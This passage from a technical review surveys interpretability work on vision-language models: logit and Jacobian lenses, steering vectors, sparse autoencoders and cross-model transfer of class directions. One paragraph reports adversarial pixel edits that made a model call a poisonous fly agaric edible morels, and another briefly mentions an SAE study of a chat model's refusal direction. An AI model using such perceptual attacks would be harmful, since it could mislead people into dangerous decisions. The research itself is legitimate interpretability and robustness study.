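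- Alive tokens depend on the picture and are closer to word vectors. They make up about 60% of the total.

Removing the dead tokens, about 30% of the total, raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's average score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sink tokens changed almost nothing, which agrees with the earlier finding that blanking register tokens doesn't affect naming.

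Like background tokens, these constant tokens shrink the difference between two class means. If 40% of the tokens are constant, the difference is only 60% as long as it would be with means taken over the alive tokens alone.

Even alive tokens rarely match the exact name of the object. Fan and colleagues checked whether the lens returned an object's label for tokens inside the object's marked box in COCO photographs. It did so for about 2% of these tokens at the input and about 10% after layer 7. This test is much stricter than Krojer and colleagues' judge, which accepts any related word. The blanking experiments showed that the object's tokens hold most of the information LLaVA needs to name it, so most of them must help it do so even though the name is not their closest word.

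### When language features can describe an image token

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether image tokens are made of the same parts as text activations. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, with a linear map, the only part they trained. Because the language model never changed, anything the image tokens share with text activations must come from the map or from processing inside the model.

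To describe the language model's activations, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other researchers had trained on text. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary, and each feature comes with a short description of the text that activates it. If an image token v is built from the same features as text, the SAE for that layer should be able to reconstruct it with a small error:

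E(ℓ) = average of ‖v − SAE_ℓ(v)‖² over the image tokens at layer ℓ

Venhoff and colleagues also measured the fraction of dictionary features that were active, since text needs only a few at a time. As a third test, they took the three most active features for each of 1,000 pictures, excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions matched the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. The researchers conclude that language features can describe image tokens only from the middle of the decoder onwards.

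The reconstruction error is a poor guide to the early layers because it isn't adjusted for vector length. Fan and colleagues found that image tokens are much longer than text tokens, and a token ten times as long has a hundred times the error when the SAE reconstructs both equally well in proportion. Matching descriptions avoids this problem, but it compares each image token only with text features from the same layer. The Mid-Layer Leap suggests that an image token at layer 2 resembles text from a deeper layer, so the layer-2 SAE might fail to describe a token that the layer-16 SAE could describe well. Applying the later SAEs to early image tokens would test this.

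Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute the late date. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B and more than 100 concepts, such as "Jupiter". For each one they computed

t = (activation of the word) − (average activation of 100 other words)

at a chosen layer. Starting from a grey picture, they adjusted the pixels until the image tokens, minus those of the plain grey picture, pointed as nearly as possible along t. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the picture showed.

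At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised the intended concept in more than 50% of the pictures made for animals and 70% of those for seasons, but only around 25% of those for everyday objects. GPT-5 had a hint about the category, and without it only animals were reliably recognisable. Recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma, but not in the middle layers of InternVL3 8B. Some pictures contained the written word instead of the thing, which could mean that the model connects "dog" with the printed letters and not with dogs. The researchers didn't count these pictures.

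The two studies are partly compatible. Wybitul and colleagues subtract a baseline from both image and text, which removes the distance between the two regions, while Venhoff and colleagues leave it in. Early image tokens may therefore lie far from text and still differ from one another along some of the same directions that text does, as in the dog and pizza example. If they do, a vector taken from words should be able to steer an image.

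### Steering images with vectors from text

Rajaram and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-NeXT 7B with ImageNet classes, building the steering vector in two ways. If u_dog and u_pizza are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two names, the first vector is

v = (u_pizza − u_dog) / ‖u_pizza − u_dog‖

For the second method, they ran the class names through the language model as text, recorded the activations at the layer they wanted to steer, and subtracted one name's activations from the other's. They added the vectors from each method to the image tokens and scored the answers as they had for the class means. Neither method did better than random vectors, and both did far worse than the class means from photographs.

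Later experiments have successfully steered VLMs with vectors from text. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took the feature for "red" from an SAE trained on a text-only model, Gemma-2-9B. They added it to the image tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, a VLM built on the same language model, as it processed a plain yellow-orange image. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, then to red. The experiment covered one concept and a very simple image, but the edit was to image tokens at layer 20, near the middle of the decoder.

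Their larger experiments are weaker evidence that text vectors work on image tokens. They averaged the activations of words that express spatial relations, subtracted the average of the other words in the same sentences, and used the result to improve answers about where objects are. The table shows the accuracy on 150 test questions, depending on which tokens they steered:

| Model | No steering | Image tokens | Text tokens | Both |
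|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

Steering the image tokens alone changed the number of correct answers by +4, −1 and +5, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from steering the text tokens. The vector also differs from a class vector because it represents spatial relations in general, so it might help the model focus on the right kind of information without changing what the model recognizes in the picture.

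*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) is a closer parallel to the ImageNet test. Xing, Liu and colleagues computed vectors for six emotions in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B, once from stories and once from pictures such as faces. They subtracted the average activation across all six emotions from each emotion's average activation, then removed directions along which neutral examples vary. The text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

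They then added the vectors to every image token while the models processed new photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, the image vectors raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 4.96 on average, making it about 140 times as likely, and lowered that of the other five emotions by 1.43. The text vectors had similar effects in all three models, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

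Two vectors can have a low cosine similarity and the same effect if the later layers respond to only part of each. For example, v_image = (0.5, 0.87, 0) and v_text = (0.5, 0, 0.87) both have length about 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.25. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding either vector has the same result.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether vectors computed from text can steer image generation, and whether vectors computed from images can steer text generation, in three models that generate both. They computed vectors from 100 pairs of short sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or from pairs of edited images. They added each vector while the model was generating the other kind of output, and compared its effect with that of a vector computed from the same kind. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% as much effect on images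 as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. A vector for formal language also made the people in generated images wear more formal clothes.

How well the vectors transferred depended on the concept. Averaged over models and layers, text vectors for emotion had 95% as much effect on images as image vectors did, but those for left and right had only 8%. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often had a larger effect than image vectors, mainly because the image vectors were weak. These experiments steered models as they generated images, so they don't directly show how a model would describe a photograph.

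### Why the ImageNet vectors may have failed

The successful studies differ from Rajaram and colleagues' in several ways, including how they built their vectors. Xing and colleagues averaged over many stories, and Zeng and colleagues over 100 pairs of sentences, which largely cancelled the quirks of any one text. Rajaram and colleagues used only the class names. A name like "whippet" can be split into several tokens, and the vector for one token may have nothing to do with dogs.

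The layer probably matters as well. Rajaram and colleagues think their text vectors failed because image tokens become more like text only in later layers, after LLaVA-NeXT has stopped using them. Their ablations suggested that the model stops using image tokens around layer 12 of 32. Venhoff and colleagues' layer 18 of 26 corresponds to about layer 22 of 32, which is consistent with this explanation. Xing and colleagues added their vectors about two-thirds of the way through the decoder. That depth should work better in Qwen3-VL, where the patching experiments suggest that the last position still reads the image tokens directly in late layers.

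The Mid-Layer Leap suggests another problem with the second method, which took the names' activations from the same layer as the image tokens it steered. If early image tokens resemble text from layers 8 to 16, a text vector from layer 4 is the wrong one to add to image tokens at layer 4. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used different depths for reading and adding vectors. It also found that word vectors from text-only models can steer image classifiers after a rotation fitted on other classes.

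The two tests also differ in their concepts and measures. The emotion test counts any shift in probability among six words, while the ImageNet test requires a written description of a new object. A clear shift in probability might still be too small to change a description. Running the emotion study's method on ImageNet classes, first in Qwen3-VL and then in LLaVA-NeXT, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the vectors.

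### Reading a word and steering with it

Adding the vector for "dog" to an image token may not make the model classify the image as a dog, even if the logit lens decodes that token as "dog". The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to image tokens, which the model itself does not do, because the information in those tokens reaches the answer through attention.

Suppose that an image token is h = (2, 1), that the lens scores "dog" by the token's component along u = (0, 1), and that attention passes on only the component along w = (1, 0). The lens gives "dog" a score of 1. Adding 5u changes the token to (2, 6) and raises the score to 6, but the component that attention passes on is still 2, so the model's answer doesn't change.

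The alignment between word and image directions did not reliably predict their effects on the models. Neo and colleagues could read the names of objects from LLaVA's image tokens in late layers with the logit lens, but Rajaram and colleagues could not steer LLaVA-NeXT with differences between rows of the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens uses. Emu3.5's text and image vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour, yet adding its image vectors in late layers had on average 87% as much effect on its writing as adding text vectors. Across all three of Zeng and colleagues' models, the rank correlation between how similar a concept's text and image vectors were (by cosine) and how well they transferred was 0.38.

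Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether the words LatentLens finds affect what a VLM does. Researchers could test this with LatentLens's stored vectors. They could average the vectors for "whippet" and for "teapot" over many captions, at the text layer that best matches the image tokens. They could then subtract the teapot average from the whippet average and add the result to the image tokens of a teapot photo. If the model then describes a whippet, the word and the pictures share a direction that the model uses.

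## Finding class directions by differentiating the decoder

Steering with a vector taken from the word "pizza" works only if the decoder responds to that vector in an image token, which was not the case for LLaVA-NeXT. Differentiating the decoder avoids this assumption. Because the decoder already turns image tokens into a class name, the derivative of that name's score with respect to a token shows which small change to the token raises the score.

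### From a word's score to a direction

Let h be an image token at some layer, and let f(h) be the decoder's final vector at the position where it answers, with everything else in the input fixed. The score of word w is u_w · f(h), where u_w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. (This leaves out a rescaling that the decoder applies just before the unembedding.) The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes when the j-th number of h does. For a small change δ,

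f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ

so the score of w changes by about

u_w · Jδ = (Jᵀu_w) · δ

The vector g_w = Jᵀu_w is the class direction. Of all small changes of the same length, the one along g_w raises the score of w the most, because a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way.

The earlier two-coordinate example, in which the lens could be used to read but not to steer, shows the difference. The token was h = (2, 1), the vector for "dog" was u = (0, 1), and attention passed on only the token's first coordinate. Suppose the decoder writes that coordinate into the second place of its final vector. J then has a 1 in its second row and first column and zeros elsewhere, so the derivative is g = Jᵀu = (1, 0). It points along the coordinate that attention passes on, although it is perpendicular to u. Adding 5u to the token left the model's score for "dog" at 2, whereas adding 5g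 raises it to 7.

Backpropagation computes Jᵀu_w in one backward pass, without computing J in full. Finding directions for 1,000 one-token class names would take 1,000 backward passes per image and would not require labels.

The derivative from a single photograph is a poor class direction, because the decoder isn't linear and the effect of a change depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose a score is the product xy of two coordinates. Its derivative is (y, x), which is (1, 2) for a photo at (2, 1) and (−1, 2) for a photo at (2, −1). Increasing x raises the score in the first photo and lowers it in the second, while increasing y raises it in both. The average derivative, (0, 2), keeps only the y component. Huang and Wang (2026) explain in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that one input's Jacobian mixes how the model uses a vector in that context with the vector's general effect across contexts,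 and that averaging isolates the general effect. For small edits, the averaged direction is the best single choice for the whole set of images, because the average change in the score equals the dot product of that direction with the edit δ.

### Selecting a property with a question

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* applies this idea to the image tokens that enter the decoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers choose a question, such as "Which word best names the thing in the middle of the image?" For each sample image they average the tokens covering the object into one vector r and differentiate the decoder's final vector with respect to r. They then average over the images, which gives a Jacobian J, a mean token r₀ and a mean final vector b. The decoder's score for word w becomes approximately

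u_w · b + u_w · J(r − r₀)

The formula assumes that every object token contributes equally to the answer and that the background contributes nothing. The blanking and shuffling experiments suggest that this simplification is reasonable for naming objects.

Different questions give different Jacobians. For a yellow taxi, the naming question gives a direction for "taxi", and a question about colour gives one for "yellow". But the Jacobians overlap. When the researchers used the Jacobian for one property to read another, accuracy stayed well above chance, though it fell by up to 28 points for names and activities. The method also depends on how the model interprets the question. When asked "What state is this in?", Qwen3-VL answered with places such as California, and so did the linear version.

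The first term of the formula is the same for every picture, so it acts as a prior. For the colour question, it made "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red" before the picture had any influence. The researchers therefore drop this term when the probe chooses from a fixed list of answers. When the probe chooses from the whole vocabulary, dropping the term produces words of the wrong kind, such as "taxi" in reply to the colour question. To prevent this, their bias gate keeps only the words that score highest on the first term (200 for attributes and 5,000 for names) and ranks them by the second term alone. On objects with names outside the estimation sample, the top word matched the model's own answer 38.2% of the time with the gate, compared with 24.2% without it and 1.2% with the first term added in full.

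The gate cannot separate two senses of one word. "Orange" is both a colour and a fruit, so it passes the gate for both questions. The linear probe named 20% of orange-coloured objects that were not oranges "orange", compared with 4% for the model itself.

### Reading object names

The data come from Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), not from ImageNet. VAW has 261,000 objects in everyday photographs, each with a name and a list of attributes. The researchers estimated the Jacobian from 16 images for each of the four most common names and then tested it on those four names and on 1,313 others:

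| Method | Four common names | 1,313 other names |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe, 16 images per name | 86.8% | – |
| Nearest class mean, 16 images per name | 84.0% | – |
| Derivative, 16 images per name | 78.7% | 24.3% |
| Derivative, 1 image per name | 77.6% | 20.0% |
| Embedding lens | 61.4% | 10.6% |
| The model's own answer | 82.3% | 28.5% |

The first column gives little support for the derivative. Both classifiers trained on labels did better, and the test is easy, since always giving the model's most frequent answer would match the model on 62.6% of these objects. The researchers say that the method aims to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. But on the four common names, the trained probe also matched the model more often, on 81.5% of objects against 75.0% for the derivative.

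The method is useful for the new names in the second column, because a trained probe has no weights for a name it never saw, while the unembedding matrix has a vector for every one-token word. With 64 images of four kinds of object, the derivative came within about four points of the model on 1,313 new names. But the two agreed on only 41.0% of these objects, so the derivative did not copy the model closely. The choice of images did not matter much, as 64 objects drawn at random gave 75.5% and 25.0%.

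### Changing object names

To steer from a source word to a target word, the researchers compute

δ = Jᵀ(u_target − u_source)

and change every token on the object by

h_i ← h_i + α‖r‖ δ/‖δ‖

At α = 1, the added vector has the same length as the object's average token, as in the earlier comparison of class means with probe weights. The question used to test the edit is worded differently from the one used to estimate J.

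With 16 images per name, the derivative succeeded in 43.8% of attempts. In the earlier comparison, class means succeeded in 28.0% and probe weights in 5.0%, both with 256 images per name. With only one image per name, the derivative reached 27.5%. At matched success, steering an attribute such as colour with the derivative unintentionally changed the object's name in 8.7% of cases, compared with 10.9% for probe weights, the better of the other two methods.

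Results for names on four other models are less favourable:

| Model | Class means, 256 images | Probe weights, 256 images | Derivative, 16 images | Derivative, names outside the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.0% | 5.0% | 43.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 30.8% | 7.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.0% | 9.0% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 15.0% | 17.0% | 48.2% | 8.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 19.0% | 4.8% |

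The derivative does best on four of the five models, and class means narrowly beat it on InternVL3.5. The success with new class names on the 4B model hardly carries over to the other models, so directions found from a class's name alone steer most of these models poorly.

When the researchers kept the same vectors but asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name the object in Chinese, the derivative's success rate fell from 43.8% to 11.7%, while its success rate on colours stayed at about 83%. An edit that made the model mistake a dog for a pizza should work in any language, so part of the effect on names may come from pushing the model towards one English word. The success rate of class means fell too, from 28.0% to 10.8%, which suggests that Chinese names were also harder to produce.

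This version of the method would be harder to apply to ImageNet, because it handles only the first token of a class name and many ImageNet names have several. Steering towards "maroon", which starts with the token "mar", never succeeded. One could avoid the problem by asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a Siberian husky?", and differentiating the score of "yes" minus that of "no". The researchers did this for 570 attributes and flipped the model's answer in 89.5% of attempts, but they did not try it on object classes.

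### Why a better reader can be a worse lever

The trained probe identified the four common names better than the model did, but steering with its weights changed them far less often than steering with the derivative or the class means. Steering depends on the direction that the decoder responds to, and a probe can use any coordinate that predicts the label, even one the decoder doesn't respond to.

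Suppose two coordinates of an image token both rise when the picture shows a dog, but the first is noisy, the second is clean, and the decoder uses only the first. With invented numbers, the derivative of the "dog" score might be (2, 0), while a probe would rely mostly on the clean coordinate and might have weights (1, 3). A step of length 1 along the derivative raises the score by 2. A step of the same length along the probe's weights raises it by 2/√10 ≈ 0.63, because most of the step changes the coordinate the decoder ignores. This is in addition to the effect described for class means and probes, where a probe's weights include features that only cancel noise.

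The derivative's advantage holds strictly only for small edits, and an edit with the same norm as the token isn't small. A linear approximation may be badly wrong at that distance, so the theory doesn't guarantee the measured 43.8%.

Colours were much easier to change than names. At the same strength, edits using the derivative changed colours in 83.5% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to the object's identity taking up a large part of the token's vector, so that an edit of a given length replaces a smaller share of the identity than of the colour. Names are probably also harder to change because more of the object's other features contradict the new answer. An animal's token pushed towards "pizza" may still encode fur, ears and legs, whereas few features of a red car besides its colour contradict "blue".

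The same difference appeared when the researchers edited pixels so that the encoder's output moved along these directions. An invisible change to a photo of a dress made Ministral 3 models treat the dress as damaged. Making Ministral 3 14B describe a poisonous fly agaric as edible morels required a larger change, which left visible noise in the picture.

### The Jacobian lens

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* has a separate Jacobian for each question. A more general version, the Jacobian lens, comes from Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced it for language models in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* defines it, the lens for layer ℓ is

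J_ℓ = average over texts and positions p of Σ_{q ≥ p} ∂h_q(L)/∂h_p(ℓ)

where h_q(L) is the final vector at position q. A word's direction is again J_ℓᵀu_w. Because the sum runs over all later positions, this direction raises the model's tendency to produce the word now or at any later point, whatever the question.

Huang and Wang adapted the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, including its image encoder. Image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens in a VLM and would dominate the average, so Huang and Wang averaged over image, text and formatting tokens separately and weighted the three groups equally. They also subtracted the average activation for ordinary photographs, because otherwise words such as "photo" and "image" ranked highest for almost every picture. On 128 pictures of 32 kinds of object, the object's name became easier to read towards the end of the encoder, harder at the start of the decoder,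 and easier again in the decoder's later layers.

Their interventions help show whether one direction is enough for a class. The model saw a national flag, such as Canada's, and answered either which country it represents or what that country's capital is. In all decoder layers, the researchers replaced the part of the activations along selected word directions with the same part from a run on another flag, such as Australia's. For the first question, replacing only the direction of the country's name changed nearly every answer to match the other flag. For the capital, replacing the directions of about eight words naming each country changed fewer than half. Five directions per country changed nearly every answer when the researchers chose them from the whole vocabulary to reconstruct the difference between the activations. For Canada, a larger set chosen this way included "maple".

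A single direction can change the name the model gives an object while leaving out information the model uses to reason about it. A model steered from dog to pizza along one direction might say "pizza" and still describe an animal's needs. The reconstruction sets have an advantage, though, because the researchers built them to capture as much of the activation difference as possible, and replacing all of that difference would amount to ordinary activation patching.

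### When the lens reads but cannot steer

The derivative outperformed the alternatives more clearly in a test on a much larger model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters. At the decoder's input, the image tokens were barely closer to any word's input vector than random vectors were (cosine 0.059 against 0.057). On a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens labelled most of the dog's patches "grass" until the middle layers. The Jacobian lens, averaged over 23 images, labelled them "dog" from about layer 12 of 78.

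They then added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the tokens covering the dog. The added vector was a fifth as long as the average token vector there. In 22 to 24 of 24 cases (12 images at two layers each), "cat" overtook "dog" in the model's scores, and the written answers changed to match. A random direction, the unembedding vector for "cat" and the difference of class means each succeeded at most once. Adding the Jacobian direction to the question's tokens instead never worked. The steered model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases.

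Class means failed here but worked in LLaVA-NeXT. These results don't contradict each other, because all the directions here had the same small length, and for small edits the derivative is by construction the most efficient direction. A longer class-mean vector might have worked. The sample is also small, and most of the evidence concerns cats and dogs.

The same procedure failed on smaller models. Lee and colleagues trained projectors for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models also named the animals correctly, but the Jacobian directions changed at most 1 of 12 answers at any strength. In some cases the directions could be used to read the class but not to change the output. The researchers do not attribute the difference to size, because GLM-5.2 also belongs to another model family and had different training. Directions computed from derivatives can therefore also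 fail to change a model's answer, perhaps because the averaged derivative describes no single image well, or because the decoder's response stops being linear soon after the small change that the derivative measures.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The Jacobian lens gives every word a direction in every model, so researchers can compare how different networks arrange the same words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests whether the arrangements differ only by a rotation. Let a_t be the direction for word t in model A and b_t the direction in model B, each minus the average over words. On one set of words, the researchers find the rotation R that makes

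Σ_t ‖R a_t − b_t‖²

as small as possible. A rotation preserves lengths and angles. If "husky" and "whippet" are 30° apart in one model and both are 80° from "teapot", an exact fit requires the same angles in the other model. The test then uses words that had no part in the fit. (The networks have vectors of different lengths, so R matches the part of the space that both can share.)

The first experiment transferred vectors from three text-only language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B and OLMo-2-13B) and one multimodal model (Gemma-3-12B) to Qwen3-VL-2B. The researchers fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, excluding words related to the 12 COCO classes in the test. For a photo of a dog, they rotated the language model's vector for "elephant" minus "dog" and added it to the patch vectors in the last block of the image encoder, just before these become image tokens.

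Over 24 pairs of classes with 30 photos each, Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% using its own Jacobian vectors. Steering only one half of a picture of two dogs side by side made the model report the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs never did this, and replacing that half with a real photo of the new object did so in 90% of tests. On questions about properties that didn't name the class, such as whether the object has wheels, the model's answers matched the new object on 74% of the questions where the old and new objects differ. Writing the new object's name in the prompt instead gave 17–21%.

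Two controls limit the interpretation. The added vector also made the model name the new object on 38% of unrelated photos and 26% of plain grey images, so part of its effect is to push the model towards a word regardless of the picture. Much of what transfers is also ordinary similarity between words. A rotation of GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur together in text, succeeded in 51% of tests. With an unrestricted linear map instead of a rotation, Jacobian vectors reached 84% and plain unembedding vectors 78%. The researchers here first fitted the map on well over a thousand words, whereas unembedding vectors failed in LLaVA-NeXT when added directly.

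### Classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. The second experiment rules out this explanation by using 19 vision transformers trained only to assign ImageNet images to 1,000 numbered classes. Here the lens uses the final layer's weight vector for each class in place of the unembedding vector, which gives a direction for each class inside the classifier.

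The researchers paired each classifier with 23 language models, for a total of 437 pairs. For each pair, they fitted one rotation on 582 to 588 class names and tested it on 120 other classes. They excluded names from the fitting set if they shared a word stem with a test class or were close to one in WordNet, so a rotation tested on "whippet" was not fitted on its nearest relatives. They then added the rotated vector to every patch of 500 validation images and measured how much the target class's score rose relative to the average score of the other classes.

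| Vector added | From language model to classifier | From classifier to language model |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own Jacobian vector | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Best unrestricted linear map | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Rotation | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled names | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The figures are in nats, so a rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the class against an average competitor by about 22. The effect was positive for all 437 pairs in both directions. Shuffling the names removed the effect, so the rotation must have used a real correspondence between the two arrangements. The rotation also recovered about 85% of the effect of a map that can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so most of what any linear map can transfer between these models depends on the angles they share.

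The transfer achieves only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector in one direction and 20% in the other. Even in a more favourable setting, with the unrestricted map and an edit deeper in the classifier, the target class rises from an average rank of 495 among the 1,000 classes to 94 and enters the top five on just over 20% of images. These edits change the classifier's scores considerably but usually don't make it choose the target.

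Most of what transfers is the broad category. About two-thirds of the rise went equally to the target's siblings in WordNet. The part specific to the target was 0.96 nats, and the target beat all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A vector for "whippet" from a language model would therefore mainly push an ImageNet classifier toward dogs in general, with a weak preference for the right breed.

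The experiment also does not establish where the shared arrangement comes from. The classifiers were trained without text, but people had sorted their training images into categories that English already distinguishes, and objects with related names often look alike. Training to name things seems to matter. When the researchers added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, encoders trained without labels, the Jacobian directions matched those of language models less well than did the directions from the same encoders with randomised layers (0.140 against 0.174 on a score of shared nearest neighbours). In CLIP-type encoders, the match came mostly from the text encoder that supplies the class vectors. LLaVA's image encoder is of this type, but the experiments do not cover the image tokens inside its decoder.

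## Splitting class directions into sparse features

The steering vector that Rajaram and colleagues built for "lemon" also made LLaVA-NeXT mention yellow clothing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, might separate the fruit from the colour. If the dictionary has one feature for lemons and another for yellow, researchers can split a class direction into its features and test which ones cause its effects.

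### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the simplest version, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z and then into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors, and z_j is the amount of vector j in the sum. Training minimises

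‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Training usually also fixes the length of every dictionary vector at 1, since it could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors.

In an invented two-dimensional example, a dictionary has the vectors (1, 0) for "yellow", (0, 1) for "round" and (0.6, 0.8) for "lemon". The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × yellow + 1.6 × round, with a total strength of 2.8. It also equals 2 × lemon, with a total strength of 2. Both are exact, but the penalty is lower for the lemon feature. Without a lemon vector in the dictionary, the activation would be split into two features, yellow and round.

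The loss is computed only on the activations in the training data. A feature for the texture of fur lowers the error only if that data includes pictures of fur, so an SAE trained on text may never learn it, even if the decoder represents fur clearly. The choice of training data also matters within text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examined the direction along which a small chat model represents refusing a request. An SAE trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features, and one trained on chat data did better. SAEs trained only on text can still learn features that respond to images, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude. But in the study by Venhoff and colleagues, SAEs trained on text described image tokens well only from the middle layers onwards.

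### The SAEs for LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues therefore trained their SAEs on images and text together, using the 1.2 million captioned images in the ShareGPT4V dataset. They trained one SAE for each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT's decoder, each on 1.5 billion image and text tokens. Each SAE's dictionary has about 32,000 vectors, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. On average, about five features were active per token.

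To find out how much the reconstructions lose, they inserted them into the running model in place of the real activations and measured

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where each L is the model's error in predicting text: with zeros at the chosen positions, with reconstructions there, and with nothing changed. If these are 6.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss. Their SAEs scored about as well as published ones for text-only models. This measure is generous, because zeros do so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good beside them.

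Questions about images were a stricter test. When SAE reconstructions replaced the activations at image tokens alone, accuracy on three benchmarks (MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA) fell slightly. When they replaced the activations at every token, accuracy fell to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. Rajaram and colleagues suspect that the SAEs handle multiple-choice questions badly because they were trained on captions and simple instructions. Five features per token may also be too few for such text.

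The good result at the image tokens is also weaker evidence of the dictionary's quality than it seems, because the same model kept writing coherent text when the researchers zeroed its image tokens after layer 12. A poor reconstruction at layer 16, 20 or 24 might therefore do little harm too. Layer 8 is the best test of the dictionary because the model clearly still depends on its image tokens there.

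### Rebuilding a class difference from a few features

Let v be a steering vector, such as the one from dog to pizza, and let w_j be the dictionary vectors. Rajaram and colleagues looked for a short weighted sum of the w_j that points the same way as v:

1. Give each feature j a coefficient x_j, which may be negative, and a number θ_j that controls whether the feature takes part.
2. Draw a random number U_j between 0 and 1 and compute S_j = σ((log(U_j / (1 − U_j)) + θ_j) / β), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. A high θ_j makes S_j likely to be near 1.
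3. Compute the mask m_j = min(1, max(0, 1.2 S_j − 0.1)). It is exactly 0 when S_j is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S_j is above 11/12.
4. Compute the approximation v̂ = Σ_j x_j m_j w_j.
5. Adjust every x_j and θ_j to lower the loss 1 − cos(v, v̂) + κR, where R is the expected share of features with a mask above 0. Then return to step 2.

The number of features in use changes in whole steps, so it has no useful derivative. Random masks make it possible to work instead with the probability that each feature is in use, which varies smoothly with θ_j. A larger κ gives a sum with fewer terms.

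In the earlier three-coordinate example, v is (−2, 2, 0). If the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) for fur and (0, 1, 0) for melted cheese, then v = 2 × cheese − 2 × fur. The cosine is 1 with both features and 0.71 with cheese alone. The method has to allow negative coefficients because v subtracts the dog, although the SAE's own feature strengths are never negative.

Fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features approximated the steering vectors well, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. The model's own neurons worked less well than SAE features for this. Approximations with as few as 20 features steered LLaVA-NeXT about as well as the full vectors, on the same coherence and steering scores. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients on images of the source class.

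This is good evidence that the dictionary contains features related to the classes. But random vectors are again an easy comparison, because they point mostly along directions that real activations rarely use. A vector from dark photos to bright ones would be a harder control. If it also took fewer than 100 features, the sparsity would be little evidence of anything specific to classes.

The number of features depends on the SAE, so 20 is not the number of parts a class has. In the lemon example, the count depended on whether the dictionary had a vector for the whole fruit, and a larger SAE may split one feature of a smaller SAE into several. The decomposition is more useful for editing. One could rebuild the "lemon" vector without its features for yellow and see whether the model then describes a fruit. When Rajaram and colleagues activated a single feature related to water on all image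 tokens, the model added a moat to its description of a cannon on dry land.

### Removing class features from CLIP

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed features from CLIP ViT-B/16 to test whether it needs them to classify ImageNet images. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on all tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer and, for each class, listed the features active on the most patches. They then replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, switched some features off, and let CLIP classify the images by comparing them with the class names.

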